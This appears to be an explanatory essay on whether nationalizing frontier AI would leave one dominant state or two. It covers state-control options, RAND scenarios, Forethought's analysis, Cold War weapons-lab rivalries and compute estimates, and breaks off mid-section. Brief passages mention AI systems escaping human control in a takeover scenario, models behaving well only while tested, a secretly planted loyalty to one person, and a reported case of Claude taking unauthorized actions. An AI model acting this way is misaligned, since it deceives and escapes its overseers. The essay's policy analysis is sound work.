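# Would nationalizing AI leave one dominant state or two rival ones?

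## What would nationalizing AI mean, and what are unipolar and bipolar outcomes?

Nationalizing AI means a government takes ownership or effective control of the companies, or the computing power, that produce the most capable AI systems. In late 2026, private companies do most of this work, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Suppose the US government merged its five companies into one state-controlled project and the Chinese government did the same with four of its own, reducing nine competing projects to two. Would the world then be closer to having one dominant power, or two?

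There were two leading states before the mergers, and there are still two afterwards. One state could become dominant only if its project pulled far enough ahead for its government to turn the lead into power before the other caught up. An American merger might widen the gap by pooling several companies' compute, staff and research secrets in one project, but it might at the same time alarm the Chinese government into a larger effort of its own.

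### The terms

A national project is a single, state-controlled AI development effort that replaces the leading companies' separate efforts. Governments can also build up control through contracts, security rules, licences or equity stakes while the companies stay private, which is usually called soft nationalization. Domestic consolidation is a fall in the number of independent frontier projects (those developing the most capable models) within one country. It does not determine how many such projects exist worldwide.

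In international relations, "unipolar" and "bipolar" describe how many great powers the world has. An AI outcome is unipolar if one state holds so much AI-derived power that no other can check it, and bipolar if two states each hold enough to check the other. The weaker of the two doesn't have to match the stronger. It needs only enough power that coercing it would do the stronger state more harm than good. In the most extreme unipolar outcome, one state has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to overcome all opposition if it chooses.

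A lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Its value depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans. Many writers place the start of takeoff at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Takeoff could be very fast if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, which accelerates progress.

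Any lead in AI depends partly on compute, the chips and processing power needed to train and run models. Engineers measure its use in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of a training run. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model, so a state can lose its lead through theft as well as to a faster competitor.

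A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, a government may see a national AI project as a way to protect its laboratories from spies, while a rival may see the same project as preparation for aggression.

### Forms of state control, from weakest to strongest

Security rules and contracts are the lightest form. A government can require clearances for researchers, set standards for guarding model weights, classify certain findings, or license large training runs. It can place permanent inspectors inside a laboratory, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants, or make requests as a large customer. These measures can hurt a company badly even if the government owns no shares in it. Axios (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department had imposed sweeping export controls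 on Anthropic and that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, treatment typically reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump told Axios that he had come to view Anthropic as a national security threat, though he signalled that relations had since improved.

An equity stake brings a government money and, depending on the terms, influence. Under a 2025 agreement, the US government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9% of its common stock but received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A "golden share" may have little financial value but lets its holder veto major decisions. The US government holds one in US Steel, as Sen notes in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* Majority ownership gives a government even more control. The US Treasury gained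 the power to choose General Motors' board when it took about 60% of the company in 2009.

Even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give Washington a financial incentive to help AI companies grow, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Axios reported on 6 June that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock, while industry advocates of public ownership had discussed stakes of 1–5%. Many people would call the Sanders plan nationalization, because the public would own half of each company. Yet the companies could continue as separate developers, so the plan need not reduce the number of American projects.

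Controlling compute gives a government more power over AI companies than most shareholdings do, because nobody can train a frontier model without a very large cluster of chips. A government might start by registering chips and requiring permits to use them, then cap how much any one organisation may use, and finally allocate the clusters itself or own them. Officials would then make the most important decision, which laboratories can train at all, even if the companies kept their shareholders and products. The United States currently exercises much less control. Sen reports that Trump says he told Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, that it could not sell certain chips unless the United States received a cut. That is effectively a charge on sales, and it leaves the companies free to divide computing power among themselves.

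The strongest form of nationalization is a single state project. The best-known description of one is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that the mood in Washington would shift around 2026 or 2027 and that a government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location.

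Nationalizing AI, as Aschenbrenner describes it, would not require formal state ownership. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government, which the laboratories would join more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). It would still be a national project because the companies' separate efforts would end and the national security state would be in charge. His reasons mostly concern the limits of private firms. He doubts that a start-up can keep Chinese intelligence services away from its model weights, he does not want a chief executive commanding what may be the most powerful weapon in existence, and he thinks commercial competition would push laboratories to press ahead when safety problems call for delay.

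*Situational Awareness* also argues that the government project must win a race against authoritarian powers and secure a clear lead. It expects that China will probably have launched a formidable AGI effort of its own by then. Its case for the most complete domestic consolidation therefore starts from a world with two contenders. It proposes consolidation as a way to get from two contenders to one, but consolidation could happen without achieving that.

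In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the same wartime comparison. Its annual report recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire an AGI capability. The proposed measures were multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a high priority for AI in defence procurement. The Commission did not propose to merge the companies, so despite its name the programme sits near the contract end of the range.

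People disagree about whether Washington would ever need to fully nationalize AI. Several frontier laboratories are part of corporations worth trillions of dollars, and separating them would bring years of litigation and might damage the industry that gives the country its lead. Officials who mainly want secure weights and military access can get both through lighter measures. Those who expect full nationalization think that a government that believed superintelligence was close would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. Soft nationalization could also gradually lead to full nationalization, because each failed measure would make the next one easier to justify.

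### Counting projects and counting leading states

Much of the confusion over whether nationalizing AI would leave one power or two comes from the word "centralized", which can describe a country or the world. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND Corporation study by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), shows how easily the two meanings can be mixed up. It arranges eight futures by how centralized AGI development is and whom it empowers. The team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, discussed an early set in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them.

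| | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple actors tightly race ("decentralized")** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads ("centralized")** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Two evenly matched national projects belong in the top row, alongside futures in which dozens of firms compete, because they are multiple actors in a tight race. Pavel and colleagues reserve the bottom row for worlds in which one actor leads AGI development. Merging companies within each country is centralization in the everyday sense, but it doesn't put this example in the bottom row.

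The New '90s and Cold War 2 illustrate the difference. In The New '90s, American companies reach AGI in unusually close partnership with their government. AI favours attack over defence because it is much better at finding software vulnerabilities than at fixing them, so Washington decides to control development directly. Everyone else trails by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in using it. In Cold War 2, AGI is so expensive that only states and large firms can build it, and the United States and China crowd out the rest. Each tries and fails to deny the other research and resources, and they end up with roughly equivalent systems. Neither dares to slow down, and autonomous weapons add to the danger around Taiwan and the South China Sea.

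In The New '90s, the government controls American AI, but that control does not by itself produce the American lead. Pavel and colleagues also have to assume that the United States depends little on other countries for its AI and can stop the technology from spreading to rivals. They suggest that rivals might fall behind because export controls leave China short of compute, strict security prevents theft, or no alternative technical route is open. Without those assumptions, the same American effort could face a Chinese equal.

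In The New '90s, large and small companies keep developing and deploying AGI in the new data centres, under government direction. The scenario therefore has several domestic developers but only one leading state internationally. The opening example is the reverse, with one project in each country and two leading states. Cold War 2 fits either a merged or an unmerged industry, because Pavel and colleagues do not specify how many companies each country has.

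Their framework is unusual in two other ways that matter for polarity. First, it places the AGI Coup in the one-actor row, although several well-resourced companies race in that scenario, because the single dominant actor is a coalition of AI systems that have escaped human control. Second, it has no column for a world in which AGI strengthens the United States and its adversaries proportionately, which is close to the bipolar outcome. Pavel and colleagues mention this as a possible fifth end state but treat it within the first two columns because, they argue, such gains tend to favour one side. They therefore place Cold War 2 under "empowers US adversaries", since the United States keeps rough parity but loses the clear edge it had before.

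In the 1990s, the United States had no equal, but it could not have overcome Russia at will because Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads. "The New '90s" would therefore describe a world of American leadership, but not a decisive strategic advantage unless AI also gave the United States a way to counter other states' nuclear forces.

The other futures cover a wide spread:

- In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, laboratories in several countries build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their adversaries' access to chips.
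- In The Wild Frontier, AGI becomes cheap enough for criminals and small groups, and states lose power to them.
- In The Corked Bottle, an accident leads to a treaty that both Washington and Beijing quietly evade.
- In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI suits centralized rule, and China spreads its influence by exporting surveillance and infrastructure.
- In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that an American lead will become permanent and takes radical action, perhaps over Taiwan.

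Pavel and colleagues present these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and chose them for their impact rather than their likelihood. Their interviewees were mainly AI experts, so alliance politics and military doctrine may have received too little weight. They are also unsure whether technical leadership brings geopolitical advantage, as much of the argument over nationalization assumes. They note that a fast follower might gain most of the benefit. The wider literature is young. As late as August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Superpowers and AGI* that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had received comparatively little rigorous attention.

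### The position at the end of 2026

Trump has ruled out fully nationalizing AI companies but said the government might take part ownership. *TIME* interviewed him on 28 September and published the interview on 1 October. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said no when asked whether he would nationalize the frontier laboratories, and "I might. Maybe I could do that" when asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel. OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July, whereas Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* traces the idea of a government stake to early 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched Trump on a transfer of shares.

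The rules on the companies are light. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release, and Fortune (2026) stressed that this is voluntary. On 29 September, leading companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord, also voluntary, on internal controls, outside audits and security measures. Trump prefers prosecution to regulation. "I have a guardrail. You know what the guardrail is? The Department of Justice," he told *TIME*, as quoted in News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026).

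Trump's interest has since extended to the chip supply. In late November he told the *New York Post* that he had thought about a government stake in Nvidia but had not raised it with the company (also reported in TASS's *Trump says US could acquire stake in Nvidia*). The day before, Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, 11 days after he resigned. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump had lobbied the board directly. According to Sen, Huang denies that Trump pressured the directors but acknowledges that the administration gave them assurances. On either account, the White House involved itself in the leadership of the most important AI chip company without owning any of its stock.

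Outside government, the argument is mainly about who should own the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he called for expropriating the companies rather than rescuing them. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, opposed the Sanders bill in June but conceded that it resonated even with conservatives (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. A transfer of ownership could satisfy Ackerman or Sanders without much changing the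 balance with China.

Congress may change the American position in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports. Lau and colleagues report a bipartisan push to tighten export controls through the year-end defence bill, but they find it still unclear what form AI legislation is likely to take.

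China has firmer legal means of directing its companies than the United States does. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and its Company Law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots that could sway opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The state also gains influence through small shareholdings. In 2021, a government-linked investor took a 1% stake and a board seat in a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By these measures, soft nationalization has gone further in China than in the United States, but it has not consolidated China's AI industry. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and several smaller firms still train their own models and compete for the same customers.

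## Would one national project end competition between AI companies at home?

Merging a country's AI companies into one national project would end most commercial competition between them. State influence alone does not stop companies from competing, as the rivalry between Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek shows. Even after a merger, teams inside the project can still compete for money and prestige, and the government would still worry about its foreign rival.

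### Why AI companies race

An AI company pays for chips, electricity and salaries long before a new model earns revenue. If a competitor releases a better model first, customers can switch quickly and investors may leave. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) lists market competition, shareholders and finite cash reserves as strong incentives to develop and release systems quickly. He adds that companies do not bear the full consequences of the risks they create. A company that skips a month of safety testing keeps the extra revenue from releasing early, but the public shares the harm if the model is dangerous.

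Companies also compete for staff. Researchers tend to prefer laboratories with the best models and the most chips, so a laboratory that falls behind may lose people to the leader. They take their knowledge with them, which widens the gap.

Fear that a competitor will reach AGI first can also lead companies to skip testing. Suppose two laboratories both want to spend three extra months testing a model. If both wait, neither loses ground, but if only one waits, the other gains three months. Neither can be sure the other will wait, so both may skip the tests they wanted to run.

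A merger would put the two laboratories under one director, who could order the tests without losing customers or staff to the other. If the project were publicly funded, the revenue motive would largely disappear. Competition for staff would weaken, though researchers could still leave for foreign companies or other industries. The fear of China would remain even without a domestic competitor to fear. Managers might also face new pressure to hurry, since they would have reason to produce something impressive before Congress votes on renewing their budget.

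### How much racing would a merger remove?

In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Hadshar and Davidson accept that fewer projects would mean less racing between Western developers, but suspect the reduction might be modest. Teams within the single project could race each other. Regulation could also restrain separate companies, so the fair comparison may be between one project and several well-regulated ones. In the example above, a rule requiring both laboratories to test for three months would do as much as a merger, if the government could enforce it.

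Competition can also make AI safer. Forethought points out that companies have reasons to scrutinise competitors' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them. It calls these "races to the top". They work best where customers can tell which product is safer. A business will notice if a model leaks its data, but is unlikely to notice if a model behaves well only when its developers are testing it. Companies therefore have weaker commercial reasons to fix less visible dangers, which may be more serious.

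Forethought calls its work a rough research note and does not measure the strength of these effects. Its conclusion depends heavily on regulation, which Forethought considers feasible but admits is hard in such a young field. If Congress could never pass effective rules, a merger would reduce domestic racing by much more than Forethought expects.

### Rivals inside state weapons programmes

Some secret, state-funded weapons programmes have contained fierce rivals. For most of the Cold War, the United States had two laboratories competing to design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, which opened in 1943, and Livermore, which opened in 1952. In the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked that "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy," according to Bartman (2023), who writes for Los Alamos.

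The Soviet Union's first nuclear test, in August 1949, led to the second laboratory. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb, and he campaigned with Air Force support for a competing laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, resisted at first. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) describes how one of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, approached the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence in December 1951. Lawrence already had a site at a former naval air station and a group of young physicists who had proved themselves in a recent weapons test. His modest plan won over the two leading opponents, J. Robert Oppenheimer and the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean.

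Livermore opened in 1952 with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000. Hacker, the laboratory's own historian, stresses that it began mainly as support for Los Alamos and had no clearly defined mission. Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, performed so badly that some observers called them "fizzles". Yet its staff soon passed a thousand and its budget reached $14 million. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that Livermore's designs were succeeding by 1955 and describes the laboratory as a deliberate competitor from the outset. The two accounts differ on whether Livermore was founded to compete with Los Alamos, but by the later 1950s the two laboratories were clearly rivals.

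The National Academies counted more than 50 formal design competitions between Los Alamos and Livermore during the Cold War. The rivalry helped make thermonuclear warheads small enough for submarine-launched missiles, which gave the United States more destructive options. It also produced safety improvements, including an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. In one case, Los Alamos showed that a bomb-powered X-ray laser under development at Livermore would not work. Forethought expects competing AI companies to scrutinize each other in this way, but these two laboratories did so while the same government funded both.

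Sybil Francis's doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, partly attributes the laboratories' different strategies to military demand, congressional support for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. None of these depended on a commercial market. The laboratories also shared results when tests failed, which competing companies would rarely do.

However, Los Alamos had no outside American rival for its first nine years. Manhattan Project scientists pursued two bomb designs in parallel, but under one command. If AI progress is fast, a national project could pass through its most dangerous period before anyone set up a second laboratory.

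Soviet missile and space programmes were even less unified. The state owned every design bureau, but *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes a "quasi-market" in which bureaus competed for military contracts, using practices that dated from the 1930s. By 1961 the bureaus of Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel were challenging Sergei Korolev, whose bureau had launched Sputnik. Some of this rivalry was an unintended result of administrative decisions. Astronautix, a space history site, traces Yangel's bureau to a decision to relieve Korolev of medium-range missiles so that he could concentrate on the first intercontinental one. Chelomei, by contrast, entered human spaceflight by proposing to send a man around the Moon on his own rocket, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*.

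Each Soviet designer needed contracts to keep his bureau running, so he promised optimistic schedules, exaggerated what his designs could do and cultivated patrons in the Communist Party. Designers also warned of American superiority and insisted that they alone could counter it. Siddiqi writes that the commission judging their proposals knew little about spaceflight and feared offending the patrons, so it often approved several projects for the same purpose. The Soviet Union made several separate efforts to land a cosmonaut on the Moon (NASA, 2013). Korolev also fell out with Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, over which propellants the N-1 Moon rocket should use, and had to continue without him. The N-1 programme ended after a series of explosions.

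Historians disagree about how much power the designers had. In *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy*, Barry (1996) finds that the party systematically restricted their influence after 1960, and that a handful of top leaders controlled human spaceflight for political ends. Yet he also finds that competition in that programme emerged in 1961–1964, so tighter political control did not prevent it.

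Nuclear tests showed whether American warheads worked, and the military chose between finished designs. In the Soviet space program, the commission had to choose between proposals it could barely assess. A national AI project with rival teams would need evaluators who could compare their models. Otherwise, teams might win resources through promises and political connections.

Rivals inside a state programme may also push it to build more than its commanders want. For *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that weapons industrialists had more say than the General Staff over what the country built, and especially over how much. Soviet nuclear forces grew largely for internal reasons and responded relatively little to American policy. His evidence is recollections of one unusual political system, but it suggests that state control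 might replace commercial pressure to race with bureaucratic pressure.

### What each form of control leaves standing

A government can take a great deal of control without ending competition, and it can end competition without buying a single share.

| Form of control | Who still develops frontier AI? | What happens to the pressure to race? |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stakes | The same companies | It changes little, because they still need customers and staff |
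| Security rules and contracts | Companies that can afford to comply | It falls if the same tests and delays bind everyone |
| Compute monopoly | Only developers to which officials allocate chips | Developers compete for officials' favour more than for customers |
| Single national project | One state-controlled developer | Teams may compete for budgets and chips |

Government ownership might eventually soften competition if the government held an equal stake in every AI company. It would gain nothing when one company took customers from another, and it could use its votes to discourage expensive contests. But it would need real influence over management, which its stake in Intel does not provide because it comes without a board seat.

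A compute monopoly is much more drastic, because officials would decide which laboratories could train at all. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US president might create one under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere by taking the necessary chips for its own project. She cautions that whether this would be legal is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

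Officials who controlled all the chips could still supply two competing laboratories, much as Washington paid for both Los Alamos and Livermore, but the competition would last only as long as they wanted it to.

### Allied companies and open-weight developers

An American merger would not automatically absorb companies in allied countries. France's Mistral, for example, could keep training its own models, but it would face a much larger state-backed competitor and depend on chips that the US government can restrict. The West would then have one leading project and several weaker ones. Allied governments might accept this in return for access to the American models, or they might fund a project of their own.

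They could also join the American one. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership that would include democracies in Europe and Asia along with companies such as Nvidia, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's financial contribution affects its access to technology, its chance to bid for subcontracts and its place in the delivery queue. He proposes starting with a pilot that would grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Allied companies would therefore get a share of the work but would no longer develop frontier AI independently.

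Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts a national project ahead of private ones on legitimacy, security and safety, but last on avoiding races, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks an allied project first on five of the seven, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. He acknowledges that the F-35 is a discouraging model in one respect, because it became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

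Open-weight developers publish their model weights for others to download. Belfield expected in 2024 that the rising cost of training would exclude academic groups, start-ups and independent open-source projects from the frontier even without nationalization. Large companies can still afford to train open-weight models, so a merger would affect them most. A national project that existed partly to protect its weights would have little reason to publish them, and a compute monopoly would stop American companies from training open alternatives at the frontier. But people could still use weights they had already downloaded, and Chinese companies could keep publishing new ones. American businesses might end up choosing between a state supplier at home and open models from China.

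### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people who favour a merger argue that AI development will end up in one project anyway, so it would be better to start early and design that project well. Forethought agrees that an early start would help if consolidation were certain, but rejects the three usual reasons for thinking it is.

As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, but economies of scale need not leave only one. Suppose that training a frontier model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion. Two companies that split the market would each earn $125 billion, enough to cover their costs. A single project would save the second $100 billion, but that saving alone does not force the companies to merge, and competition may produce enough innovation to justify the duplication. American antitrust law also discourages monopolies. The calculation somewhat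 favors Forethought's position that more than one company could survive, because two competitors would probably cut prices and shrink total revenue. The market might have to be worth well over twice the training cost to support a second company.

Another reason is that the leader might use AI to automate its own research, improve faster than everyone else and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks governments could make the risk very low if they implemented the right measures well. They could have outsiders oversee how the leading company trains and uses its systems. They could also require it to offer other businesses cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). But selling weights to more companies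 would give foreign spies more places to steal them.

The last reason is national security. Governments will almost certainly want to be closely involved in AGI, but they can do this through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. Forethought still considers consolidation plausible, and acknowledges that Forethought itself is not very close to the US government.

### Concentration of power at home

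Even if a merger reduced racing, it would give a small group of people control over the most powerful AI in the country. Forethought considers this the main drawback. The project would have more resources than any company has now, and it would have no domestic competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses. It would also have less commercial reason to sell its best models widely, so people outside the project would have less access to advanced AI.

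A merger would also bring the project closer to the government. A president has limited time and can work much more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Forethought fears that this would make a coup easier. Someone inside the project could secretly train the AI to obey a particular person, and fewer outside experts could discover it.

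Its proposed remedies are meant to recreate some benefits of competition. The project could train and safety-test the basic models, then share versions close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The government could require the project to disclose its capabilities and risk analyses, limit its ties to the administration, and bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Hastings-Woodhouse adds internal auditors, a protected channel for staff to dispute safety decisions, and a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models.

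Forethought doubts that these arrangements would last. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its competitors, but a national project would share its models only as a matter of policy, which officials could reverse whenever it became inconvenient. Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

The US government deliberately kept its nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore competing for decades, which is some evidence that a national AI project could preserve competition too. But neither laboratory could have used its designs to overrule Congress, and the armed forces controlled the finished weapons. An AI project could operate its own systems, which might help its leaders outmanoeuvre their supervisors.

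Forethought tentatively thinks that centralizing Western AGI development would do more harm than good, partly because it expects China to respond by speeding up. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone more worried about that danger might accept more concentrated power to reduce racing. The choice would also depend on the government's competence, because a government too weak or too partisan to regulate five companies might be no better at restraining its own project.

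## How far ahead of China could a pooled American project get?

A merged American project would start with more chips and researchers than any single company has today. Its lead over China, in months, would be roughly:

*present lead + gain from pooling − time lost to bureaucracy and departures − additional leaks − China's gain from its own pooling*

Chinese companies already learn a great deal from American models, so the current American lead is smaller than it would be if nothing leaked. An estimate of a pooled project's lead should therefore count only how much a merger would change the leaks, and that change could help the United States.

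### The present lead

Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

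Some narrower comparisons give smaller gaps. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights and most leading American ones do not, but the estimate compares types of release rather than countries. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, but only on cyber tasks. A country could be close behind in hacking and further behind in scientific research.

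Epoch dates each model by its public release, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds about two months to the gap.

Voluntary delays by American companies may now be shortening the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers need to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it has time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will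 wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Other delays came earlier. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

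Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A delay of that length may also mean more lost progress than it once did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the American lead depends on the best American model, so it would shrink by the full six weeks only if Anthropic had the best one and no other American company overtook it in the meantime. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

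Delaying a release is different from delaying training. If Anthropic finishes a model and keeps it internal, the gap measured by public releases shrinks, but Anthropic still has the model and Chinese companies have to wait longer to learn from it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far either kind of delay sets a company back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining. Still, Anthropic had told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in that filing would have carried legal risk.

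### Chips and export controls

The United States has far more AI compute than China, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Epoch's data for May 2025 put China second with about 15%, a ratio of about five to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese laboratories, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

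The 75% figure measures where computers are located, regardless of who uses them, while IFP's ratio measures the compute available to AI developers. IFP's ratio matters more for training frontier models, although a government that seized compute could redirect some of other industries' share to training. American companies have also installed many more chips since May 2025.

Export controls account for much of the difference. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but it has lifted a ban on the H200, an older Nvidia model. Beijing initially turned the H200 down, preferring to build up its own chip industry. Chinese laboratories also get smuggled American chips and rent others from foreign cloud providers, though ChinaTalk warns that Washington may soon cut off the rentals. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026)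 suggests that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to up to nine months.

Based on how AI capabilities have historically improved with compute, IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months by training on the outputs of American models, which would leave a lead of 6.5 months. That is very close to the measured gap, but the match only modestly supports the estimate, because there is little evidence about how much Chinese companies gain from copying.

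### What merging the companies' compute would add

The most useful public calculation of what a national project could do with its chips is in Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025). They assume the US government starts the project, pools private compute, and spends a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. They don't recommend or predict such a project.

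The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US national income in its peak year, and NASA received about 0.8% at Apollo's peak. When Berg and Ho wrote, those shares were equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion. They suppose that the pooled project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. If the project then uses all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, it can complete a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

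They check this against what American companies were already buying. They value the AI hardware in the country at about $99 billion and, based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, expect companies to add about $230 billion a year. That would give the United States computing power equal to about 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Running all of it for 100 days would provide about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

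Berg and Ho's headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the largest training run when they wrote, and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho think a determined government could supply it.

The estimate based on Nvidia's sales assumes no government money. It adds up the chips that companies were already on course to buy and puts them under one organisation. Merging the companies would therefore give the project much of its advantage, even if the government never added an Apollo-sized budget.

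Berg and Ho estimate that merging would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five, and that this alone would bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. A simple formula shows why:

*years gained = ln(increase in compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute)*

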